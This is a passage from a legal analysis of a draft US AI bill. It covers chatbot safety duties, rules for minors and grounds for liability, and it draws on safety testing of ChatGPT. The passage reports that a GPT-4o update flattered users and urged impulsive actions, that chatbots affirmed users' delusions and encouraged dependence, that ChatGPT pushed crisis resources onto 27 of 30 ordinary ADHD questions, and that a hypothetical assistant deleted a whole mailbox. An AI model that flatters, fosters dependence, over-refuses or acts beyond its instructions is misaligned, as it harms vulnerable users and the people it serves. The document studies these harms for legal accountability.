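Section 101(b) instructs the FTC to write rules "establishing minimum reasonable safeguards", but it does not list any safeguards or set a deadline. Elsewhere, the draft gives the Department of Energy 90 days to start a testing program for advanced AI and the FTC 18 months to issue guidance for online platforms. The chatbot duty would take effect 180 days after enactment even if the FTC had not issued the rules, so developers could spend years under a duty without knowing what it requires at minimum. A court can order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay, but such cases are hard to win without a statutory deadline.

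The word "minimum" suggests that a developer could follow every rule and still be careless, for instance if it knew of a danger the rules didn't address. Title I has no safe harbor guaranteeing that following the rules satisfies the duty.

The March text dropped the risk assessments that would have accompanied the FTC's rules. Companies would have had to examine how their algorithms, "engagement mechanics" and data practices contribute to harm. The biggest loss is probably the review of engagement mechanics, the features that keep people talking, because those features can set a company's revenue against its users' health. The FTC might restore the assessments by rule. Its data-security rule for financial companies already requires a written risk assessment as part of their safeguards.

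The FTC could also borrow from state laws. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. A California law in force since January 2026 has a similar requirement. It also requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety.

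Companies are contesting whom such laws cover as well as what they require. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to word state rules to exempt some of their key products. They would find it harder to get such exemptions from the FTC, because the draft itself defines "chatbot" broadly.

### Fixed rules for minors in Title V

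Title V, called the GUARD Act, specifies what a company must do, unlike Title I. Anyone who makes a chatbot available would have to require an account from every user and verify the user's age. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze all existing accounts until their holders proved their age. A typed birth date would not be enough. The age check would apply to adults as well as minors, and companies could use a reliable method other than government ID, although MeriTalk described it as a government-ID check for underage users.

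Title V would bar anyone under 18 from using an "AI companion", which it defines as a chatbot that gives humanlike responses and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Every chatbot would have to disclose that it is not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that. No chatbot could pose as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional. Title V would also make it a crime, with fines of up to $100,000 per offense, to offer a chatbot while knowing or recklessly ignoring that it may solicit minors for sexual conduct. The same penalty would apply to chatbots that encourage suicide, self-harm or imminent violence, whatever the user's age.

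It is hard to say whether ChatGPT is an AI companion. OpenAI sells it as a general assistant, but "facilitate" is an easy standard to meet. Testers for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, told ChatGPT that their friends thought they talked to it too much. It replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me" (*ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). If ChatGPT is a companion, Title V would ban every American under 18 from using it. If it is not, a 15-year-old could keep using it, and that user's protection would depend mostly on the much vaguer chatbot duty.

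Ambrose, who writes for a technology-policy think tank, thinks age verification and blanket bans are ineffective ideas carried over from social media. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

### Finding the harms

Title I does not specify how developers can prove that they were careful, or require them to keep records. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The orders were part of a study, not an enforcement case, but they show what the FTC might ask for. A developer that could answer the same questions with dated documents would be in a strong position under Title I. Records can also hurt a developer, since investigators can demand them. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety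 in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

A careful developer would begin by studying how people use its chatbot. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that was 1.2 million people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent show signs of emotional dependence and 0.07 percent show signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users, so if the rates have held, more than 1.5 million people a week now show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm.

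Having published these figures, OpenAI can hardly claim that it did not foresee suicidal users. Smaller developers would also struggle to claim this after news coverage such as CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, which described how chatbots reinforce delusions by affirming grandiose or paranoid ideas. OpenAI's figures do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, however. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product with a billion users will have many who are in danger. OpenAI also cautions that the estimates are rough and that the groups overlap.

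This step fails if the developer doesn't look for harm. OpenAI's investigators at one time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child-exploitation material, but not for self-harm or distress, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Under Title I, ignorance would not be a defense, because the test is what the developer could reasonably have foreseen. Some developers may still prefer not to collect data, to avoid creating embarrassing memos. Mandatory risk assessments would have countered that incentive.

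Checking conversations for harmful behavior is also getting easier. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that review millions of conversations and find such behavior, including some that users apparently did not notice.

### Testing before release

A developer would then test its chatbot on the harms it had found, and record the failures as well as the average score. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental-health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. The new version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in 91 percent of 1,000 critical conversations, compared with 77 percent for the previous version, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*.

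ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) misreads the remaining 9 percent as how often ChatGPT fails to direct people to help. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be quite different. A response could also fall short for reasons other than omitting a helpline.

Short tests miss safety failures that appear only in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Since that admission, a developer that tests only short exchanges would have trouble defending its testing as reasonable.

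OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50 percent in tests involving suicide and self-harm, and by 16 percent in tests involving harm to others. But OpenAI did not give the starting rates. The FTC would want to know them, because a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 percent to 30 or from 60 percent to 90.

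A test can also cover too few conditions. Common Sense Media (2025), working with a Stanford laboratory, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still consistently failed to recognize other mental-health conditions that affect young people. A developer that tested only explicit statements about suicide would get good scores and miss those failures.

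Evidence that a developer overrode a warning can be especially damaging. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on sycophancy* that it had not caught the problem before launch. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other measurements looked good. In a case under Title I, the FTC would probably start with those testers' comments.

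### Checking that the safeguards work

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 and promised protections in areas such as self-harm and eating disorders, and alerts to parents "in limited high-risk situations". Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts that summer, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis referral.

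| ChatGPT's response to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered a hotline, a professional or another medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The testers ran the two rounds weeks apart, so the differences could come from a change in the underlying model or from the new teen settings. They also did not measure how often their scorers agreed. Uncertainty about the cause matters less for the chatbot duty than for a scientific study, because OpenAI is responsible for both the model and the settings.

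The parental alerts did worse. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parents' accounts, then wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for a few minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent links the account. This may explain some of the failures, but testers had linked several of the accounts more than three hours before writing. According to Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, the new version behaves much like the old one and parents would not be able to tell (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

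A safeguard's failure does not by itself prove that the developer was careless. One of the fictional teenagers in the test was a 14-year-old who warned that her abusive father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A careful developer might well withhold an alert in that situation. But the testers received no alerts for the other characters either, so concern for the child's safety probably does not explain the missing alert.

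Comparison with other products is better evidence. Common Sense Media found that mental-health apps built for teenagers called a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. OpenAI could answer that a general chatbot with a billion users cannot work like a specialist app, and Common Sense Media accepts that some difference is reasonable. Its tests in July 2026 found that Google's AI search features also missed signs of children in crisis, according to CSBA's *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search*. A developer might cite this to show that its product is no worse than the rest of the industry, but courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless.

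Too much caution is also a problem. ChatGPT offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, although the experts thought none of the questions needed them. Teenagers who constantly see such messages may stop reading them.

Protections for minors do not help if the chatbot treats a child as an adult. For seven days, testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds but discussed middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never turned on the teen protections. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it could not have known such a user was a child. Title V would address this failure by no longer letting companies rely on the age a user types in.

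OpenAI can change its voluntary standards for users under 18 at any time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for legal duties rather than voluntary commitments, partly in response to claims that Character.AI's products contributed to teenagers' suicides.

### Monitoring and correcting

After release, a developer has to find out what happens in real conversations. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers, programs that label content, which scan text, images and audio in real time, supported by human reviewers. OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it receives.

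These failures show up as delays. In Common Sense Media's tests before the August launch, one alert reached the parent three hours after the first crisis-level message, and another took three days. A developer should therefore record when its system flagged a conversation, when somebody reviewed it and what they did. With closer monitoring, a company also reads more of people's most private conversations, so reasonable care cannot require it to monitor everything.

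Danger can build up over conversations that each look harmless. To catch this, OpenAI has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs and keeps the summaries for a limited time. But when a tester described hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then claimed to be joking, ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult.

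A developer that finds a problem must fix it within a reasonable time. OpenAI was fast to begin withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, three days after releasing it, but slower to introduce break reminders. The Times investigation, which appears in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that OpenAI's safety researchers had proposed the reminders after a study of heavy users. The researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Nothing happened for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. The doubts about the study may have been fair, but a reminder imposes almost no burden, so under Hand's formula even weak evidence of serious harm would justify one.

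ChatGPT now has break reminders, but they do not seem to track how long a teenager has been using it. In nearly 2,000 prompts, Common Sense Media's testers saw only two reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. An FTC rule on reminders would have to specify that usage time keeps accumulating when the user opens a new chat.

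An update can also undo a safeguard that used to work. Before the August launch, ChatGPT named a hotline in 63 percent of its replies to the depression prompts that called for a referral, and afterwards in 3 percent. A developer can catch such a drop at little cost by running the same tests on every update. If it never ran them, or saw the result and released the update anyway, the FTC would have a good argument that the developer had not taken reasonable care.

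## Proving a careless design, a missing warning or a broken promise

Only the FTC and the states can enforce the chatbot duty, so an injured person who wants to sue must do so under Title VII. Under section 711(a) of the draft, the claimant must prove one of the title's four grounds by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the ground is more likely than not to be true. Every ground except strict liability depends on what the developer did or said.

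The draft takes its rules of proof almost word for word from the AI LEAD Act. The sponsors' summary of that bill names the four grounds but doesn't explain how to prove them. Leake & Andersson trace the bill partly to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative state legislators and businesses. That origin may explain why a bill meant to make AI companies easier to sue contains a design test that manufacturers generally like.

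### Harms that count

Ordinary products liability tends to matter only when somebody suffers physical harm, according to *Unsettled Law* (2024), but Title VII's definition of harm also includes financial and reputational injury, mental anguish and emotional distress. If an AI tax program invents a deduction and the user has to pay a $9,000 penalty, the penalty is a harm. Losses that follow from another person's harm count too, such as a widow's loss of her husband's companionship.

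The claimant need not have used the system, because the harm only has to be an effect of its use. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a landlord that an applicant has a conviction for arson, and she loses the apartment. Title I does not protect her because she is not a user, but under Title VII she has suffered both financial and reputational injury. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who argues that a language model's output can support a defamation claim even though no human wrote it. Under Title VII, the applicant would have to prove one of the four grounds, such as a careless design.

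One harm on the list is a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Lanphear asks what this means and how anyone would show it. A companion app that persuades a lonely man to stop seeing his family might be an example. The "highly offensive" test comes from privacy law, where it screens out trivial complaints. It is unclear whether the test also limits the anguish and distress listed earlier in the same clause. If it doesn't, a student upset that a chatbot called his essay dull has suffered a harm, though he would still have to prove the rest of his claim.

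Damage to the AI system itself does not count as property damage. Products-liability law usually has the same exclusion, so a buyer whose purchase merely breaks must rely on the sales contract. But if a $3,000 robot lawnmower burns itself out, its owner has suffered a financial injury, and Title VII includes financial injuries without exception. The drafters probably did not mean the financial-injury clause to cancel the property-damage exclusion.

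### What counts as design

Title VII defines design to include selecting the training data, training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning the system, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear as the usual result of the development process. This mostly prevents a developer from arguing that nobody designed a harmful behavior because it emerged from training. If a chatbot learns from web forums how to hide an eating disorder and passes on the tips, that behavior is part of its design even though no engineer wrote it.

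The developer could still argue that a reply that appears once in ten million conversations is not a "usual result." It could also argue that a design claim covers only foreseeable risks, and that it could not have foreseen a behavior that surprised it. The claimant would answer that developers know training produces unplanned behaviors, which is why they test for them. This answer is more convincing for a familiar problem such as flattery than for one that nobody had seen before.

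### A reasonable alternative design

The claimant must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care in the design and that this failure was a proximate cause of the harm. Section 711(b)(1) also requires that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that omitting it made the system "not reasonably safe". The article *Restatement Third, Torts* calls this test by far the most controversial provision of the 1998 Restatement. Critics complained that it forced injured people to pay for technical proof that a safer design was feasible.

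Proving carelessness mostly overlaps with proving an alternative design. Twerski and Henderson, the Restatement's principal drafters, explain in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that they restated Learned Hand's negligence formula without the word "negligence" because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability. In their version, the alternative design is the precaution that the company should have taken. Title VII again labels the test as negligence.

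Under the usual test, as summarized in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), an alternative design must be safer, economically feasible and practical. For AI, *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests content filters trained on attempts to defeat them, and argues that choosing easily circumvented safeguards is unreasonable if stronger ones were feasible. A claimant could also propose cleaner training data or a model that agrees less readily with its users.

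The alternative design must be a safer version of the same product. Twerski and Henderson point out that removing the alcohol from an alcoholic drink makes it safer but destroys its value to everyone who drinks sensibly. The maker of a companion app would say the same about an emotionally distant chatbot. A claimant would do better to propose an affectionate chatbot that also recognizes when a user is in crisis.

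A claimant might try to avoid the test. It applies to claims that a system is "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design", and the definition of design includes testing. She could therefore allege only that the developer tested carelessly, without calling the design defective. A court would probably reject this approach, since lawyers could reword almost any design claim the same way.

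### Design claims without an alternative

If a design is "manifestly unreasonable", the claimant does not have to prove an alternative design. Title VII does not define the phrase. Barnes & Thornburg's summary of the draft highlights this exception, but its history suggests that it would seldom help claimants. Under pressure from critics, Twerski and Henderson added a similar exception to the Restatement's comments, covering very dangerous products with minimal social value. They excluded products that are widely available and widely used. They found that over the next ten years no court relied on the comment to condemn a whole category of products, and that an Iowa court declined to apply it to a trampoline.

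The exception would be a poor fit for a general chatbot with a billion users and a better fit for an app that turns photographs of classmates into nude pictures. But Title VII puts the exception in the statute itself and leaves out the limits in the Restatement's comments, so a court would have more freedom to use it.

Sometimes the accident itself is evidence of a defect. Twerski and Henderson note that if the steering fails as a new car leaves the dealership, nobody could say the maker reasonably designed it to fail. Title VII allows a similar inference when an incident is of a kind that "ordinarily" results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. An AI assistant that deletes a whole mailbox when its user asks it to archive one email might qualify. A suicide after months of conversation probably would not, because most suicides have nothing to do with a defective product.

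Lanphear doubts that the word "ordinarily" can work for large models, whose behavior depends on their training data, guardrails, setting and prompt. She also thinks the clause is more generous to claimants than most state law, which requires them to rule out other reasonable causes.

A claimant who relies on the inference may still have to prove an alternative design. Title VII expressly waives that requirement for manifestly unreasonable designs but not for the inference, and a developer would argue that the omission was deliberate. The claimant seems to have the better argument, because there is little point in letting her prove a defect without identifying it if she must then describe the design that would have fixed it.

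### Choosing the right version

The alternative design must have been available "at the time of sale or distribution". For a coffee pot, that is a single day, but a hosted chatbot, which runs on its developer's computers, may change every week under the same name. It may even change within a conversation. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that the service may switch to another model for a single message on a sensitive subject.

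The release date of the harmful version is a more natural date of distribution than the day the user signed up. A developer might argue for the sign-up date, but that would make little sense for somebody who joined in 2023 and was hurt by a model that did not exist then. A claimant could instead argue that the company distributes its system again every time it answers a message.

The date of distribution matters if the developer found a fix after the release and took two months to install it. If distribution happens only at release, the fix came too late to be an available alternative. If each message is a new distribution, as the claimant argues, the fix was available for most of those two months. The claimant's reading stretches the word "distribution", but without it Title VII would be hard to apply to careless operation, which Title I expressly covers.

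The claimant also needs a copy of the old version to test. Title VII does not require developers to keep retired models. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit, but if a model changes weekly, the old version could be gone before anyone complains.

### Comparing two versions on the same conversations

Suppose a woman named Dana comes to believe her late father is sending her messages through radio static. Throughout May, version 1 of a chatbot agrees with her. She spends $40,000 on radio equipment, stops sleeping and ends up in the hospital. In June the developer releases version 2, which it has trained not to affirm delusions. Dana's lawyer argues that version 2 is an example of a reasonable alternative to version 1.

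Her expert runs both versions on the same 1,000 test conversations, each ending with a message from a deluded user. Clinicians mark a reply as a failure if it affirms the delusion.

| | Version 2 fails | Version 2 passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 fails | 40 | 260 | 300 |
| Version 1 passes | 20 | 680 | 700 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The failure rate falls from 30 percent to 6 percent. But Dana already knows that version 1 failed her, so the top row is more useful. Version 2 gave a safe reply in 260 (87 percent) of the 300 conversations where version 1 failed.

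She must also show that safe replies would have prevented her harm. If her psychiatrist puts that chance at 60 percent, the chance that version 2 would have prevented the harm is 0.87 × 0.60, or about 52 percent, which is just enough. If the psychiatrist says 50 percent, the chance falls to 43 percent and she loses. A jury would not do this multiplication, but it shows how a claimant with excellent test results can still fail to prove causation.

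The developer's lawyer would first try to keep version 2 out of the trial. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars using a later safety improvement to prove carelessness or a defect. Dana could still use version 2 to prove that a safer design was feasible, but only if the developer disputes this, so the developer might concede the point. She would have a stronger argument with an alternative that existed before May, such as a competitor's chatbot or a safer version that the developer had finished but not released.

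If the court admits the comparison, the developer's expert would attack the choice of conversations, which can exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 on difficult mental-health conversations. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3 percent to 92.6 percent, so failures fell by about 90 percent. OpenAI estimated that failures in actual use fell by 65 percent. The difference may be partly because OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. Almost any other model will look better on questions chosen because the old one got them wrong, even if it is no safer overall. Dana's expert should therefore choose the conversations without looking at either version's replies.

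The experts would also argue about the grading. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The developer's expert would call many of the 300 failures matters of opinion. Dana's expert would reply that the same clinicians graded both versions, so their disagreements can hardly explain a fivefold difference.

Dana's conversations also ran to many replies. If version 2 fails in 6 percent of replies and each failure is independent, it has a 71 percent chance of failing at least once in 20 replies. The developer's expert would conclude that version 2 would probably have affirmed her delusion too. But version 1 would fail about six times in those 20 replies and version 2 about once, and Dana's expert would say that one bad reply is far less dangerous than six.

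Neither calculation is quite right, because one bad reply makes the next more likely. OpenAI tested its later GPT-5.1 model on long conversations that already contained bad replies from earlier models. That test is hard, but it cannot show how Dana's conversation would have gone if version 2 had answered from the beginning.

The alternative design may also have drawbacks. Twerski and Henderson describe an Illinois case over a car seat that gave way in a rear-end crash and left the driver with severe brain damage. Ford argued that the seat was safer overall because it protected other people in other kinds of collision. A chatbot developer could similarly argue that version 2 is worse for everyone who is not deluded. GPT-5's October update lowered its score on a test of factual questions from 46 percent to 44, but that loss is small compared with the large drop in dangerous replies. In 2026,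 OpenAI also found that adding safety notes about earlier conversations did not meaningfully change which replies users preferred in everyday chats.

A clearly better version 2 does not prove that version 1 was "not reasonably safe". If it did, every improvement would make the previous model defective. Dana has a strong argument because failures fell from 300 in 1,000 to 60. If they had fallen only from three to two, the developer should win.

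### Missing warnings and instructions

For a warning claim, the claimant must prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it from the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. She must also prove that a reasonable warning or instruction would have reduced the risk, that leaving it out made the system not reasonably safe, and that this lack of care was a proximate cause of her harm.

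A warning is adequate if a reasonably prudent person would have given it and it tells an ordinary user enough about the risk and how to use the system safely. Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. This warns people about wrong answers, but not about safeguards that weaken in long conversations. Developers can hardly claim not to know about that risk after OpenAI's admission.

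Under Title VII, courts would consider what the developer knew when the system "left the developer's control". An open-weight model leaves that control when its developer publishes the weights, and Title VII has no duty to warn about dangers discovered later. The Restatement has a separate rule for such warnings, but the drafters did not copy it. A hosted chatbot never leaves its developer's control. A developer might argue that the claim can therefore never succeed, but a court would more likely count everything the developer had learned by the time of the harm. Companies that host their models would then have a broader duty than those that publish the weights, which the drafters probably did not intend.

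Developers do not have to warn about a risk that is open and obvious to an ordinary user. Most adults know that a chatbot is not a doctor, but fewer know that it may agree with a delusion. For users under 18, Title VII presumes that no risk is obvious. The presumption depends on the user's real age, so it protects a 15-year-old who told the chatbot he was 30. Parties can usually rebut presumptions in federal civil cases, and a developer might rebut this one by showing, for example, that the user had written a school paper on the danger that later hurt her.

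Causation is often the hardest part of a warning claim to prove. Dana was convinced that her father was speaking to her, so she might have ignored any warning on the screen. Courts in many states presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning, but Title VII has no such presumption. Causation may be easier to prove when the missing instructions were for professionals. If X-ray software is unreliable for small children and its manual omits this, a radiologist can testify that she would have read those scans herself.

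### Promises in marketing and safety reports

As with a coffee pot wrongly labeled "dishwasher safe", the claimant need only prove that there was a promise, that it was broken, and that the breach was a proximate cause of harm. Title VII defines an express warranty to include any "material, positive statement", factual claim, promise or description relating to the system, as well as any sample or model of it, which could include a demonstration. Ordinary sales law requires the statement to be part of the basis of the bargain and excludes a seller's mere opinions. Title VII has neither limit, and does not expressly require the claimant to have read the statement. But it is hard to show that a broken promise caused harm if nobody relied on it. "Positive" probably means definite rather than favorable, so courts would likely still ignore vague praise.

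OpenAI's announcement of its October 2025 update and its later description of ChatGPT for Teens contain statements of several kinds:

| What OpenAI stated | Likely a warranty? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It believes that ChatGPT can be a supportive space | No | This is an opinion, with no standard to measure it against |
| It trains its models to direct people to crisis helplines, though they may fail in rare cases | Yes, a narrow one | OpenAI promises the training, not a correct reply every time |
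| It estimates that its latest models are over 95 percent reliable in long conversations | Possibly | A baseless estimate might break the promise, but a single bad reply would not |
| ChatGPT for Teens alerts parents in limited high-risk situations | Yes | This describes what the product will do, although "limited" leaves some room |

The parental alerts would support the best claim. Suppose a father let his daughter use ChatGPT because of them, and he received none while she wrote about suicide for a week. He could testify that he would have gone straight to her room if he had been alerted. OpenAI would rely on the word "limited", but a parent would surely expect the limited situations to include explicit talk of suicide.

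A published safety report is harder for claimants to use, because its caveats narrow the promise. For example, OpenAI's addendum says its error rates do not represent average use. The definition also creates a bad incentive, since lawyers may advise companies to publish vague reassurances instead of exact failure rates, which give claimants more statements to test.

### Breaking a safety rule

If an AI system does not comply with an "applicable covered product safety statute or administrative regulation", Title VII deems it defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. Section 711(b)(4) applies this to design claims and section 711(c)(5) to warning claims. Compliance is evidence in the developer's favor, but a jury may still find a defect.

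Courts already treat safety rules much this way. *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability* explains that they treat violating a standard as negligence in itself, but complying with one as only evidence of care. Lanphear still calls the provision biased and notes that it goes further than the European Union's new product-liability directive, under which a violation creates only a presumption of defect.

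A claimant who proves a violation still has to prove causation. Suppose a chatbot omits a required reminder that it is not human, then tells a nurse the wrong dose of a drug. If she already knew she was using a chatbot, the missing reminder doesn't help her case. The developer could also object that section 711(a) requires carelessness, and that "defective" does not mean "careless". A court would probably reject this, because the provision would achieve little if the claimant had to prove carelessness separately.

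The odd phrase "covered product safety statute" seems to come from replacing "product" with "covered product" throughout an older text. Since a covered product is an AI system, the phrase literally means a safety law for AI systems. General rules on cars or medical devices might not count, even when the car or device contains AI. But the phrase is not limited to federal law, so New York's requirement that companion chatbots have a suicide protocol might count.

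The biggest uncertainty is whether violating the FTC's minimum safeguards for chatbots would prove a defect under Title VII, which does not mention them. If it would, users who cannot sue under Title I could sue under Title VII over the violation, probably without having to find an alternative design.

A developer would argue that Title I regulates how companies behave, treats violations as unfair or deceptive practices, and leaves enforcement to the FTC and the states. The developer would add that Congress would have let users sue if it had wanted them to enforce these rules. The claimant would answer that the safeguards are administrative regulations about AI systems, meant to prevent harm to users. Courts have also long applied safety rules in negligence cases even when individuals could not enforce those rules directly. The claimant's argument is stronger, at least for safeguards that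 govern what the chatbot does.

The argument that a product is defective because a rule was broken is weaker when the rule concerns paperwork. Title VII applies when the "covered product" does not comply, so a chatbot that fails to give a required crisis referral could be defective, but a late risk assessment would be a violation by the company rather than a defect in the chatbot. A breach of Title I's general duty of reasonable care probably would not make a product defective under this provision either, because that duty sets no specific standard for a product to meet.

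Much would then depend on how the FTC worded its rules. A toaster either has a grounded plug or it doesn't, but a chatbot might refer 97 out of 100 suicidal users to a hotline. If the rule required a referral every time, each of the three failures to refer would be a violation, and the chatbot would be defective with respect to the risk of suicide. Those failures would be only weak evidence of a violation if the rule required a reasonable system for detecting users at risk.

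## The strict-liability claim compared with negligence

Suppose a company sells an app that answers parents' questions about children's medicines. A father asks how much acetaminophen to give his three-year-old daughter, the app gives him an adult dose, and her liver fails. The company had tested its app more thoroughly than any competitor had tested its own. That testing would be a strong defense against a claim of negligent design, but it would not defeat a strict-liability claim, the fourth ground in section 711(a).

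Under section 711(a)(4) of the draft, the girl's lawyer must prove that the app was "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the company sold or distributed it, and that this condition was a proximate cause of her injury. Section 711(d)(1) makes the company liable even if it "exercised all possible care in the design or distribution" of the app. The company is also liable even if the girl never bought anything from it or agreed to its terms.

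The claim covers foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. If parents often type a child's weight in pounds into a box labeled "kilograms", the company should have expected the mistake and cannot avoid liability by blaming them.

### A rule from 1965 next to a rule from 1998

The strict-liability claim copies section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, with edits from the AI LEAD Act. Nearly all of the edits help claimants. The American Law Institute endorsed section 402A in 1965, and the vast majority of states have since adopted it, according to CALI's textbook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*.

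| | Section 402A | Strict claim in Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Anyone in the business of selling such products | Any developer, even one that gives the system away |
| Harm | Physical harm to people or property | Also financial, reputational and emotional harm |
| Care that is no defense | Care in "preparation and sale" | Care in "design or distribution" |
| Later changes to the product | It must reach the user without substantial change | The developer escapes only if a substantial modification was the sole cause |

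The draft's rules on design and warnings come from section 2 of the 1998 Restatement, with "developer" in place of "seller or other distributor". With a few exceptions, the Restatement's alternative-design test applies whether the claimant calls her claim strict liability or negligence.

The American Law Institute wrote its 1998 rules to replace section 402A, its 1965 rule, and its page for the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* describes the work as superseding that section. But the AI LEAD Act uses both. It applies the 1998 design test to the negligence claim and keeps section 402A as a separate ground for liability, without defining "defective".

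### Whether the strict claim requires an alternative design

Suppose the medicine app gives a dangerous dose once in a million answers, and no known design would do better. The negligence claim fails because the girl's lawyer cannot point to a reasonable alternative design. The strict-liability claim also fails if it has the same requirement, but the draft is unclear about whether it does.

The girl's lawyer would start with the structure of section 711. Subsection (b) sets out rules for the careless-design claim in (a)(1), subsection (c) for the warning claim in (a)(2), and subsection (d) for the strict claim in (a)(4). The alternative-design requirement is in (b), which refers to (a)(1) by number four times, so the reference is unlikely to be a slip. Courts usually presume that Congress acted deliberately when it put a requirement in one provision and left it out of a nearby one. The lawyer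 would add that (d)(1) rules out care in "design" as a defense, which would be odd if the strict claim did not cover bad designs.

The company would reply that the requirement applies to claims that a system is "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design". Those words match the strict claim, while the careless-design claim in (a)(1) uses neither "unreasonably dangerous" nor "defective". The company would also argue that the lawyer's reading makes the careless-design claim redundant, since no plaintiff would prove carelessness and an alternative design if she could recover the same damages without proving either. Courts try to avoid readings that make a provision redundant.

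The careless-design claim would still have some uses. Title VII allows a defect to be inferred from the accident itself only for that claim, and applies its provision on broken safety rules only to careless designs and warnings. A claimant who cannot identify what went wrong inside a model might therefore prefer to allege negligence. Claimants also have a financial reason to prove carelessness, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can lead to punitive damages and tends to increase awards for pain and suffering (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*).

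The company's best precedent is probably *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*. In 1999, Tiburicio Ledesma crashed a nearly new Ford pickup, and its rear axle assembly came apart. He blamed a manufacturing defect, while Ford argued that the crash had broken the axle. The judge asked jurors whether the truck had a manufacturing defect and defined a defect as any "condition" that made it unreasonably dangerous. They awarded Ledesma $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial, partly because an "undifferentiated 'condition'" could have led jurors to base their verdict on a bad design, for which Texas requires proof of a safer alternative.

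Title VII's strict-liability claim also refers only to a "condition", so the company would want a federal court to follow Texas and require a safer alternative. But Texas requires one for design-defect claims in general, while Title VII expressly requires one only for careless design. The Texas case therefore does not settle which Title VII claims the requirement should cover.

The Alabama Supreme Court softened section 402A in 1976. It let claimants copy the section's wording into their complaints without alleging negligence, but it kept a concept of fault in the governing law. A federal court would find that harder under Title VII, which expressly makes the developer "strictly liable".

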